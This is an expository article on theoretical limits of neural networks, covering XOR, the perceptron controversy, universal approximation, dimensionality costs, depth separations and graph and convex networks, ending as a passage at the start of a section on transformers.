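# What Mathematical Theory Says About the Limits of Neural Networks

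## What a claim about a network's limits has to specify

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs come close to the desired ones. Such networks recognise images, translate text and, as large language models, write programs and answer questions. Since the 1940s, mathematicians have studied what these functions can and cannot compute. Some of their theorems are impossibility results, which establish that no network of a stated kind can do a stated task within stated resources. In public debate, people often reduce these theorems to slogans such as "transformers can't count", which omit the exact kind of network, resources and task. The outcome of most disputes about the limits of networks depends on these details.

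### Neurons, training and transformers

The smallest part of a network is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant 0.5 turns the inputs (3, 1) into ReLU(5.5) = 5.5, and the inputs (1, 3) into ReLU(−0.5) = 0. An older kind, the threshold unit, outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

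A layer is a row of units that work in parallel, and its outputs are inputs to the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. The architecture is the network's fixed design, including the number of layers, their widths and how they connect. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts.

Training needs a loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. Suppose the tiny network f(x) = v · ReLU(w · x) starts with w = v = 1 and should output 6 for x = 2. It outputs 2, so the loss, taken as the squared difference, is 16. Gradient descent computes how steeply the loss changes with each weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Here both slopes equal 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with a step size of 0.01 both weights rise to 1.16. The output becomes about 2.69 and the loss falls to about 10.9. Real training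 repeats this step many times, over large collections of examples and often billions of weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reduce training to an architecture, a dataset, a loss and an update rule, and point out that none of it is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight at every step. They argue that theory is hard because these parts interact in complex ways.

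A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers. An attention layer then gives each position information from itself and earlier positions. For every position, the layer computes three lists, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the current position and each earlier one by how well their keys match the current position's query, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and adds up the values weighted by those shares. Each share is proportional to e raised to the score, so scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 give shares of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the corresponding values are 6, 2 and 0, the position receives 4.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 5.

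After attention, a small ordinary network processes each position separately. The model repeats these two steps through a fixed number of layers, then produces a probability for every possible next token. A single pass is one run from the input to one output token. To write a sentence, the model appends the new token to its input and runs again. A model's chain of thought is the intermediate tokens it writes and then reads before it answers.

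### Four questions in one

"Can a network do this task?" bundles together four questions with separate answers.

Expressivity is the question of whether suitable weights exist at all. In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) says that a class F of functions expresses a yes-or-no task if ∃f ∈ F ∀x: f(x) is the correct answer. Zhao warns that this definition is empty unless F is restricted. The set of all mathematical functions, for example, includes one that correctly classifies every computer program by whether it ever stops, although no algorithm can compute that function. A task marks an architectural limit if no setting of the architecture's weights solves it within stated resources.

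A claim about a network's limits has to specify the network's size. Universal approximation theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist for a very wide range of functions, but this is of little practical use if the network needs more units than anyone could build.

Learnability is whether a stated training method finds good weights with a feasible amount of data and computation. Zhao illustrates the gap between computing a function and learning it with cryptography, where some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. Another example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Small networks can compute parity, but gradient descent often fails to find the weights that do so.

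Generalisation is whether a result holds on inputs that were not used in training. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists first studied expressivity and then generalisation, but found that deep networks train and generalise better than classical guarantees could explain. Much recent theory therefore aims to predict average behaviour accurately instead of guaranteeing worst-case behaviour.

The same separation appears in the standard accounting of a network's error. Suppose that the best conceivable predictor errs on 2% of new inputs, because the data are noisy. The best weights in the chosen architecture err on 3%. The weights that fit the training examples best, which are a finite sample, err on 7%. Gradient descent stops somewhere else, at weights that err on 12%. Then

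12% − 2% = (3% − 2%) + (7% − 3%) + (12% − 7%).

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the architecture. The second is the estimation error, which comes from learning from a finite sample, and the third is the optimisation error, which comes from imperfect training. An impossibility result about expressivity gives a lower bound on the first term. If a theorem shows that suitable weights exist, the first term is zero but the other two are unchanged, so the network in this example would still err on 11% of new inputs. The third term can be negative, because weights that fit the training data less closely sometimes do better on new data.

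### What a claim must fix

Take the sentence "networks cannot multiply". It is true or false depending on at least six choices.

- Exact or approximate answers. A ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many flat pieces, and the graph of x · y is curved, so no ReLU network of any finite size multiplies real numbers exactly. Approximation is easy, though. The product equals ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)², and straight segments of width 0.1 follow the curve of a square to within 0.0025. Twenty ReLU units in one hidden layer are enough to draw those segments, so they multiply any two numbers between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0025.
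- Fixed or growing size. One network with a fixed amount of memory fails on whole numbers that are long enough, for the dull reason that the product no longer fits. If the network may grow with the number of digits n, the sentence is false: networks with a fixed number of layers, and a number of units that grows as a fixed power of n, multiply n-digit numbers exactly.
- Worst case or typical inputs. A network that goes wrong only when the first factor ends in 0000 is right on 99.99% of random pairs. It fails a worst-case standard all the same.
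- Numerical precision. The common 16-bit number format holds every whole number up to 2,048 and has no way to write 2,049. A network that must return 3 × 683 as a single number in that format cannot do it, whatever its weights. One that returns the digits separately can.
- One pass or many. A transformer that must state the product at once has a fixed number of layers to work with. If it may write out the partial products first, it gets a fresh run through all its layers for every token, and a failure in the first setting is no evidence of failure in the second.
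- Unproved assumptions. The positive results about multiplication need none. For the reverse task, recovering two large primes from their product, a theorem that no network of feasible size succeeds would have to assume that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. A theorem of this kind is a conditional theorem, and it is worth as much as its assumption.

Nobody can check the claim that "networks cannot learn to multiply" until it specifies a training method and the data available for training.

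### XOR by hand

The best-known impossibility result is small enough to prove in a few lines. Exclusive or, abbreviated XOR, takes two bits and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so it is parity for strings of length two. Suppose that a single threshold unit with weights a and b and threshold t computed it. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ t
- (1, 0) must give 1, so a > t
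- (0, 1) must give 1, so b > t
- (1, 1) must give 0, so a + b ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so better training or more data cannot help.

A network with two hidden threshold units can compute XOR of two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. The hidden unit h₁ fires when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, h₂ fires when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and the output unit fires when h₁ − h₂ > 0.5.

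| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The number of hidden units a network needs can depend on whether its inputs also connect directly to the output. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, draws a network that needs only one hidden unit because it has these direct connections.

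A second proof that a single threshold unit cannot compute XOR seems more elaborate than two inputs require, but it is useful later. Minsky and Papert (1967) gave it for the complement of XOR in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*. Swapping the two inputs never changes the answer, so if weights a and b worked, using their average for both inputs would also work. The weighted sum would then depend only on how many inputs are on. For XOR, it would have to be below the threshold when neither input is on, above it when one is on, and below it again when both are on. This is impossible because the sum is a linear function of the count and so cannot rise and then fall.

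### The perceptron episode

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, studied the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. A perceptron has a grid of input points (the "retina"), a layer of association units that are each connected to some of the points, and an output unit that compares a weighted sum of their signals with a threshold. Only the weights into the output unit change during learning. Rosenblatt had shown that if suitable weights exist, his correction procedure finds them after finitely many steps. This result settled learnability for the perceptron, but not expressivity, which concerns the tasks for which suitable weights exist. Minsky and Papert remarked that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing about expressivity.

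One measure of how difficult a property of a picture is to decide is its order. A property has order k if k is the smallest number for which a weighted sum of units, each depending on at most k points, can decide it. Some properties of the whole picture have low order. Convexity, for example, has order at most 3, because a figure fails to be convex exactly when two of its points have a midpoint outside it, and a single unit can check all three points.

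The order of parity is n, the number of points in the retina, which is the highest possible, so at least one unit must take input from all n points. The averaging argument used for XOR shows why. Rearranging the points does not change parity, so the weights can be chosen to depend only on how many points a unit takes input from. If that number is at most k for every unit, the weighted sum becomes a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of lit points. The polynomial must change sign n times as the number of lit points rises from 0 to n, but a polynomial of degree k can change sign at most k times. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had a retina of 400 points and, as Olazaran reports, allowed each association unit at most 40 connections, so by this theorem no setting of its weights could have computed the parity of its retina.

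The other famous result concerns connectedness, whether the lit points form a single piece. Its order grows without limit as the retina grows. For a grid of 100 by 100 points, Minsky and Papert wrote in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), some units must each depend on many hundreds of points. They had a simpler argument, based on the same contradiction as XOR, for units confined to a small patch of the retina. A long figure can be in two pieces that a change at either end would connect, while both changes together would leave it in two pieces. No unit's patch includes both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the weighted sum add. Each change alone must raise the sum above the threshold, so both together raise it further and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

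These theorems limit perceptrons whose units are connected to only part of the input, not all networks with a hidden layer. A network can compute the parity of n points using n hidden threshold units, each connected to the whole retina. The k-th unit fires when at least k points are lit, and the network adds the units' outputs with alternating signs +1, −1, +1 and so on. The sum is 1 when the number of lit points is odd and 0 when it is even. This construction uses 400 hidden units for the Mark 1's retina, and for two points it is the XOR network in the table.

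Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with several trainable layers, and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert later accepted part of the blame, writing in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that the book had proved much less than that and had misled readers by suggesting that one-layer machines were the heart of the approach. By then, networks with hidden units were learning XOR from examples. One that Papert discusses needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle, which he thought could impress or disappoint readers depending on what they wanted to believe.

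The later success of multilayer training did not refute the theorems. As an undated online comment posted under Minsky's name points out, nearly all of them concern whether suitable weights exist, and a better way of searching for weights cannot change that. The comment also conjectures, admittedly without proof, that even a multilayer network without loops needs about as many layers as there are points in the retina to recognise connectedness. That is wrong as a claim about all such networks. One layer can mark every pair of neighbouring lit points as joined, and each further pair of layers can join any two points that are both joined to some third, which doubles the length of path covered. Fourteen doublings cover paths of 16,384 steps, longer than any path a 100-by-100 grid can hold, so about thirty layers are enough. This construction needs something like a trillion units per doubling,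 so a claim about the network's size, rather than its number of layers, would have been fair.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people, too, cannot see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and that perceptron researchers had only ever seen the one-layer machine as a "temporary handhold". Olazaran's history supports the second point. Rosenblatt had published long lists of his machine's weaknesses by 1962. Researchers knew that hidden layers would fix some of them, but they had no procedure to train those layers.

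The book's effect on funding is harder to establish. In the popular account, it stopped neural network research for a decade or more, and Minsky said something close to this in a 1981 profile. Olazaran's interviews point to earlier causes. Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, recalled that Rosenblatt was failing to attract larger sums well before 1969. Two other leading groups, one under the engineer Bernard Widrow and one at the Stanford Research Institute, had left the field by the mid-1960s. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965. One of Rosenblatt's colleagues blamed the loss of his last grants on the Mansfield Amendment, which tied the Pentagon's 1970 research budget to military needs.

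None of this entirely clears Minsky and Papert. Their arguments had circulated for years before the book appeared, and Papert admitted that he felt some hostility and wanted to stop money going to applications he considered misleading. Olazaran treats the book as the final push in a crisis already well advanced, which seems the most defensible reading of the dates. Bottou, a machine learning researcher who wrote the foreword to the 2017 reissue, came to think that whether the book killed the research was "the wrong question". He found it more useful to ask what Minsky and Papert understood that the network researchers of the 1960s had missed.

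## Which functions a network can represent, and how large it must be

Minsky and Papert's theorems concern hidden units that each connect to only part of the input. If every hidden unit connects to the whole input, a network with a single hidden layer and enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This is the universal approximation theorem. It concerns only expressivity and does not specify how many units are needed, although people sometimes cite it as proof that neural networks can do anything. Much of the theory since 1989 has been about the number of units required.

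### The universal approximation theorem

A network with one hidden layer of m units computes

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Here x is a list of d numbers, σ is the activation function (the fixed function inside each unit, such as ReLU), and the a's, w's and b's are the weights. Let K be a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let σ be continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function f on K and every ε > 0, there are a width m and weights for which |F(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K. The width may depend on both f and ε, so the theorem does not give a single width that works for all functions.

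George Cybenko proved a version in *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function* (1989) for sigmoidal units, whose output tends to 0 for very negative inputs and to 1 for very positive ones. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar's survey, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White reached the same conclusion that year by a different method. Leshno, Lin and colleagues established the exact condition on σ in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (1993).

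Polynomial activation functions fail because adding width does not raise the degree of F. If σ(z) = z², then F is a quadratic at every width, and every quadratic differs from x³ by at least 1/4 somewhere on the interval from −1 to 1. Extra layers remove this obstacle, because squaring a square gives a fourth power. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* that, under mild conditions, any activation function that is not a straight line or flat plane works for deep networks. Without the constants b₁ to bₘ, a ReLU network outputs 0 whenever all its inputs are 0, so it cannot approximate even the constant function 1 there.

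A function that gives yes-or-no answers jumps between 0 and 1, so it is not continuous. Cybenko proved a second theorem for such functions, in which the network may be wrong on a region of volume at most ε, such as a thin strip along the boundary between the two answers.

### A proof for one input

With ReLU units and a single input between 0 and 1, the proof is a recipe. Divide the interval into m equal parts at the points tₖ = k/m, and join the points (tₖ, f(tₖ)) with straight segments. If qₖ is the slope of the segment that starts at tₖ, then

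s(x) = f(0) + q₀ReLU(x) + (q₁ − q₀)ReLU(x − t₁) + … + (qₘ₋₁ − qₘ₋₂)ReLU(x − tₘ₋₁)

draws exactly those segments. At each tₖ one more unit switches on and changes the slope from qₖ₋₁ to qₖ.

Since f is continuous on a closed, bounded interval, it is uniformly continuous, so for a large enough m it varies by less than ε within every part. Inside each part, s lies between the values of f at the two ends, so s differs from f by less than ε.

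For f(x) = x² and m = 2, the slopes are 0.5 and 1.5, and the network is 0.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5). At x = 0.75 it gives 0.625 instead of 0.5625, and this error of 0.0625 is the largest between 0 and 1. The theorem applies only to that interval. At x = 10, the network gives 14.5 instead of 100. The output of any ReLU network with one input follows a straight line once x is large enough, so no such network stays close to x² on the whole number line.

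Peyré (2026), in *From MLP universality to ConvNet Universality*, extends the recipe to any number of inputs using sums of exponentials e^(q·x), where each q is a list of numbers. Because the product of two such exponentials is another one, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem implies that these sums can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on K. Each exponential depends on x only through the single number q·x, so the one-input recipe can replace it with ReLU units that take q·x as their weighted sum, and the network still has one hidden layer.

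Neither step bounds the number of exponentials a function needs. Cybenko's own proof is even less constructive, since he assumes that some continuous function cannot be approximated and derives a contradiction. The theorem also doesn't provide a training method. The recipe computes the weights from the values of f, but someone training a network has only examples.

### The cost of many inputs

Suppose that f has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and is Lipschitz with constant 1, meaning here that f changes by no more than the largest change in any single input. We can approximate f by dividing the input space into cells of side ε and assigning each cell the value of f at one of its corners. The error is at most ε, and there are (1/ε)^d cells. For an error of 0.1, one input requires 10 cells and ten inputs require 10¹⁰. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so it would require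 10⁷⁸⁴. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

The method uses more cells than it needs. If it takes each cell's value from the centre, the cells can be twice as wide, and 5¹⁰ of them, about 9.8 million, are enough for ten inputs. No method can manage with much less stored information. A permitted function can have a pyramid of height 0.1 in each of those cells, pointing either up or down. Every combination of choices is allowed, and any two of the resulting functions differ by 0.2 somewhere. One network cannot be within less than 0.1 of both, so each function needs its own setting of the weights. The weights must therefore hold at least 5¹⁰ bits, one for each cell.

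That argument bounds the number of bits, not the number of weights, because a single real-valued weight can hold unlimited information. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) gives lower bounds on the number of weights. If small changes in the target must lead to small changes in the weights, a network that can approximate every Lipschitz function needs on the order of (1/ε)^d weights. Without this requirement, the general lower bound is only on the order of (1/ε)^(d/2), or 10⁵ instead of 10¹⁰ in the example. Very deep networks can need fewer than (1/ε)^d weights because they store many bits in individual weights, as Kratsios and colleagues recount.

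Smoother functions need smaller networks. For functions with n bounded derivatives, the exponent in the required network size falls from d to d/n. With ten inputs and ten bounded derivatives, the exponent is 1, the same as with one input and one derivative, though the constants also depend on d and n. Yarotsky's deep networks attain this rate up to a logarithmic factor. So depth alone does not remove the curse of dimensionality for these broad classes of functions, and avoiding it requires further assumptions about the target function.

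### Barron's theorem

The best-known assumption of this sort is due to Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. He considered functions that are sums, or integrals, of waves:

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̃(ω) dω.

The vector ω gives a wave's direction and frequency, and f̃(ω) its size. Barron measured how much a function oscillates by adding up the sizes of its waves, each multiplied by its frequency:

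C = ∫ |ω| |f̃(ω)| dω.

If C is finite, then for every n, some network with one hidden layer of n sigmoidal units approximates the function with an average squared error of at most (2rC)²/n on the ball of radius r. The number of inputs does not appear in this bound. For example, a single wave of frequency 5 has C = 5, so the bound on the ball of radius 1 is 100/n. Some network with 10,000 units therefore has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1, whether the wave has ten inputs or a thousand.

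Barron's proof uses random sampling. He writes f as an average over a possibly infinite collection of units, then draws n of them at random from a suitable distribution. The average squared error of such a sample falls like 1/n, however large the collection is, so at least one choice of n units must do at least that well.

Barron's bound depends on the network having adjustable units. With n functions fixed in advance and only the amount of each left to adjust, the squared error for the worst function in Barron's class falls no faster than n^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, reducing the squared error tenfold then takes 100,000 times as many functions, compared with ten times as many units under Barron's bound for a network.

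This is consistent with the 9.8 million bits, mainly because Barron's theorem covers a different class of functions, and also because its error is an average over inputs rather than a worst case. The required number of units can still grow exponentially with the dimension, because C, as Barron points out, is often exponentially large in d. If C doubles with every added input and equals 2³⁰ for a function of thirty inputs, the bound gives about 5 × 10²⁰ units for an error of 0.1 on the unit ball. Smoothness alone guarantees a finite C only if the function has about d/2 + 2 continuous derivatives, a condition that becomes stricter as inputs are added. In effect, the theorem identifies a class of functions that are easy to approximate in high dimensions. Whether the functions behind images or language belong to it, with a moderate C, is an empirical question. Barron's examples are encouraging: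 for the bell-shaped Gaussian function C is at most about √d, and sums, products and some compositions of well-behaved functions remain in the class.

### What depth adds

All the networks so far, apart from Yarotsky's, could have a single hidden layer. The standard argument for more layers starts from the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Between 0 and 1 it equals 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2), so two units compute it. Applying the function twice produces two teeth, because the output of the first tent covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 once as it rises and again as it falls. Each further application doubles the number of teeth. Twenty applications take 40 units in 20 layers and produce a sawtooth with 2²⁰, about a million, straight pieces.

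A single hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575 units to produce the same graph, because each ReLU unit adds at most one bend. The graph of a network with l hidden layers of m units each has at most (2m)^l linear pieces, so two layers need at least 512 units each, and four layers need at least 16 each.

Approximating the target is no easier than computing it exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when a long straight piece of a shallow network's output crosses many teeth, it cannot both rise and fall with the target, so the network is wrong by a substantial amount on average. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves a theorem of this kind for every depth. For each whole number k, there is a function that a constant-width network with on the order of k³ layers can compute, but that networks with on the order of k layers cannot approximate unless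 they have on the order of 2^k units.

The guaranteed saving from depth appears only in fairly large networks. In Mukherjee and Talukdar's version for ReLU networks, the deep network has 3k³ + 12 units, and the theorem rules out networks of at most k layers and 2^k units. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units and the excluded ones have at most 1,024, so the theorem shows no saving. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units and the excluded ones have up to about a million, but the target function then has roughly 2^8,000 teeth, too many for any ordinary number format to tell apart.

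The main objection to the sawtooth as evidence for depth is its steepness. In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), Telgarsky already noted that its slope after k applications is 2^k, and that the advantage of depth can disappear in analyses based on slope. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) makes this precise by measuring a network's size with a norm, which reflects how large its weights are. The norm needed for the sawtooth grows exponentially with the number of times its teeth are doubled, at every depth, so deep networks have little or no advantage. The separation therefore holds for a particular measure of size, the number of units. Anyone who cares about large weights, for instance because training tends to keep weights small, could reasonably discount it.

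### Squaring a number

The sawtooth also helps with functions that are not steep. Yarotsky used it to approximate x² between 0 and 1, starting with the line f₀(x) = x, which agrees with x² at both ends. If a segment joins two points of the curve x² that are a horizontal distance h apart, the largest gap between the segment and the curve below it is h²/4, at the midpoint. Lowering each midpoint by h²/4 moves it onto the curve and halves the width of the intervals.

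This correction is the same on every interval, because x² bends equally everywhere. It is therefore a row of identical teeth, and tents produce those cheaply. With gₛ for the tent applied s times, the approximation after m steps is

fₘ(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4^m,

with a largest error of 4^−(m+1). At x = 0.75, for example, g₁ = 0.5 and g₂ = 1. The successive approximations are 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625, which is exactly 0.75².

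Nine steps give an error of 4⁻¹⁰, about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. According to *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), each layer needs at most 5 units to compute the tent, carry x forward and keep track of the sum. The nine layers therefore need at most 45 units in total. The one-layer recipe needs 512, one for each of the 2⁹ straight pieces of f₉.

| Error below | Steps | Units in a deep network of width 5 | Units in one layer for the same pieces |
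|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9 | 45 | 512 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 14 | 70 | 16,384 |
| 10⁻¹² | 19 | 95 | 524,288 |

For approximating x², depth gives no advantage at an accuracy of one in a thousand. It does at one in a million, and a better-designed single layer would not change this much. The best straight segment over a width h has a maximum error of h²/8, so a single layer needs at least 354 pieces, and hence 353 units, to reach one in a million.

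The nine layers can also be reduced to three. Eight ReLU units can compute g₁, g₂ and g₃ at once, because all three bend only at multiples of 1/8. Applying the same eight units to g₃ gives g₄, g₅ and g₆, and a third layer gives the rest. One more unit in each of the second and third layers carries the running total, which brings the network to 26 units. Most of the saving at this accuracy comes from the first few layers.

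Once a network can square, it can multiply, because a product can be written as a difference of two squares. It can then use products to build polynomials, and polynomials to approximate smooth functions. Yarotsky obtained his rates this way. He also proved that, for any function that has two continuous derivatives and is not a straight line or flat plane, a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers needs a number of units that grows as a power of 1/ε to approximate the function to within an error of ε. If the number of layers can grow, approximating x² takes only on the order of log(1/ε) units.

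### One extra layer in high dimensions

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, compared one hidden layer with two. They constructed a function of d inputs, with values between −2 and 2, that a network with two hidden layers can compute with a width on the order of d^(19/4). A network with one hidden layer needs a width exponential in d to bring its average squared error below a fixed constant, no matter how large its weights are. The slopes of their function grow only as a power of d, so the objection to the sawtooth is much weaker here.

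Their function is approximately radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on the distance of x from the origin. Two hidden layers suit such a function well because the first squares each input separately and the second receives the sum x₁² + … + x_d², leaving only a function of that number to compute.

The lower bound uses the same wave decomposition as Barron's theorem. A hidden unit's output varies only in the direction of its weight vector, so all its waves point along one line. Weighting by the distribution of inputs thickens each line into a tube. A network with w units covers w tubes through the origin, and in d dimensions these take up only about a w·e^(−d) fraction of a large sphere centered at the origin. The waves of a radial function spread evenly in all directions. If much of the function consists of high frequencies, which lie far from the origin, the tubes miss nearly all of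 that part unless w is exponentially large in d.

This fits with Barron's analysis, which singled out radial functions as a case where C is typically exponential in d. Barron also observed that C can become much smaller if the network receives the square of each input, which is what the extra layer supplies. Eldan and Shamir show that a network with one hidden layer must be very large to approximate some radial functions, so for those functions the large constant is not just a weakness of Barron's bound.

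Their theorem is less informative about networks of practical size. It holds only above some unspecified dimension, and for d = 100 the factor d^(19/4) is about three billion. It shows that no general method can convert two hidden layers into one without a large increase in network size, but a particular task may not need the second layer.

### From algorithms to networks

Estimates of network size based on smoothness are set by the function that is hardest to approximate in each class. By the usual measure, the square root can be as rough as the path of a randomly jittering particle, although it is much easier to compute. Kratsios and colleagues therefore measure a function's difficulty by the length of an algorithm that computes it. They describe the algorithm as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of elementary operations without loops, and prove that a network can imitate it operation by operation.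 If the circuit computes a function f to within ε on a bounded set of inputs, the network computes f to within 2ε.

For circuits that only add and multiply, with a fixed number of inputs to each operation, the network's depth is at most a constant times the circuit's depth, and its width is at most a constant times the total number of inputs, outputs, operations and wires. When the circuit may also take maximums, the general bound contains a factor k^Δ, where k is the largest number of inputs to an operation and Δ is the circuit's depth. With k = 2 and a depth of 30, that factor is about a billion. Kratsios and colleagues describe such factors as part of a generic worst-case bound, and individual algorithms can require far smaller networks.

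Shortest paths are a good example. Take ten towns with a road between every pair, and ask for the shortest route between each pair, given the 45 road lengths. As a Lipschitz function of 45 inputs, this would need 10⁴⁵ cells for an error of 0.1. But a standard algorithm goes through the towns one at a time and checks, for every pair, whether a detour through that town is shorter. A ReLU network can make this comparison exactly, since

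min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

One layer can handle all 45 pairs for one town, with 45 units for the comparisons and 45 to carry the current distances forward, so ten layers of 90 units solve the problem exactly. Kratsios and colleagues obtain a similar contrast for other activation functions. With those functions and a fixed number of towns, the number of weights grows only in proportion to log(1/ε), up to smaller factors.

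The figures of 900 units and 10⁴⁵ cells are consistent because the larger one is the number needed by a method that works for every Lipschitz function of 45 inputs, and most of those functions have no short description. Having many inputs therefore does not put a task beyond networks if someone can write down a short algorithm for it. However, the size bounds count real-valued weights and do not account for numerical precision or training time. They also assume an architecture in which every weight can take any value.

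### Limits that extra width or depth does not remove

Some ReLU networks are too narrow to approximate certain functions, however deep they are. If every layer has only one unit, the network's output either never decreases or never increases as its input grows, because the same is true of each layer. Such a network cannot get closer than 1/2 to the tent function, which rises and then falls. More generally, Mukherjee and Talukdar report that ReLU networks with d inputs, one output and unlimited depth can approximate every continuous function at width d + 1 but not at width d.

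Other limits come from rules about the weights, which are often deliberate. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position of an image or signal, so that a shifted input gives a shifted output. Peyré shows that, for signals that wrap around at the ends, convolutional networks with filters spanning the whole signal can approximate every continuous function with this symmetry. In this setting, sharing weights excludes only functions that lack the symmetry.

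Networks for graphs are more limited. A graph consists of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and the answer should not depend on how the nodes are numbered. In a message-passing network, each node's state starts as a list of features. In every round, each node adds up messages from its neighbours and updates its state, using the same rule as every other node. After the last round, the network adds up a contribution from each node and computes the answer from the total.

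A procedure that Boris Weisfeiler and Andrey Leman published in 1968 determines which graphs message-passing networks can tell apart. It first colours each node according to its features. In each round, it replaces every node's colour with a new one that records the old colour and how many neighbours the node has of each colour. *Universality and invariance* (Peyré, 2026) proves that two graphs have the same collection of colours after L rounds if and only if every message-passing network with L rounds gives them the same output.

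No message-passing network can distinguish a ring of six identical nodes from two separate triangles of the same nodes, at any width and after any number of rounds. In both graphs every node has two neighbours of its own colour, so all twelve nodes keep the same colour and the network gives both graphs the same output. If the task is to count triangles, the correct answers are 0 and 2, so the network is wrong by at least 1 on one of the graphs. It also cannot decide whether a graph is connected, a property that was also difficult to compute with perceptrons.

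The limit depends on the information the network receives. If the nodes have distinct labels, the network can tell this pair apart, because a node can then pass on which neighbours it has. For graphs up to a fixed size, Peyré shows that networks of this kind can approximate every continuous function that gives the same output for graphs with the same colours.

Input-convex networks are a second case. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Engineers build convexity into networks for problems such as optimal transport, finding the cheapest way to move one distribution of material onto another. To guarantee convexity, they forbid negative weights on the outputs of hidden ReLU units but leave the weights on the original inputs unrestricted. With one input, these networks can approximate every convex function if they are wide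 enough. *Convex neural networks* (Peyré, 2026) shows that with two inputs, no fixed number of layers is enough, however wide the network.

His counterexample for one hidden layer is f(x, y) = max(0, x, y), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Take the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), and for any function h compute

D(h) = (sum of h at the corners) + 3 × (h at the centre) − 2 × (sum of h at the midpoints of the sides).

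D is 0 for a plane and never negative for a single ReLU unit. The network is a plane plus a sum of ReLU units with nonnegative weights, so D is at least 0 for the network too. For f, the corner values are 0, 0 and 1, the centre value is 0, and the midpoint values are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, so D(f) = 1 − 2 = −1. D therefore differs by at least 1 between the network and f. The absolute values of the multipliers in D add up to 12, so an error of at most e at each point can change D by at most 12e. The network's error must therefore be at least 1/12, whatever its width.

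An ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer has no such difficulty, because negative weights let some of its bends cancel others. An input-convex network with two hidden layers of one unit each computes f exactly, as ReLU(ReLU(x − y) + y). But two hidden layers fail on max(0, x, y, −x − y − 1/2), and Peyré proves that for every fixed depth there is a convex function that input-convex networks of that depth cannot approximate to arbitrary accuracy. This limit disappears if the depth may grow with the desired accuracy, since each additional layer can add one more plane to a maximum. Peyré also notes that the unavoidable error can be too small to see in a plot of the function, in which case a network of fixed depth may still be accurate enough in practice.

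## What a transformer can compute in a single pass

The networks in the last section take a fixed number of inputs. A transformer applies the same weights to inputs of any length, so input length can impose a new kind of limit. A transformer may be able to solve a task on short inputs but fail once the inputs are long enough, whatever its weights. In most theorems about transformers, the architecture stays fixed while the input length n grows.

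### Layers as sequential steps

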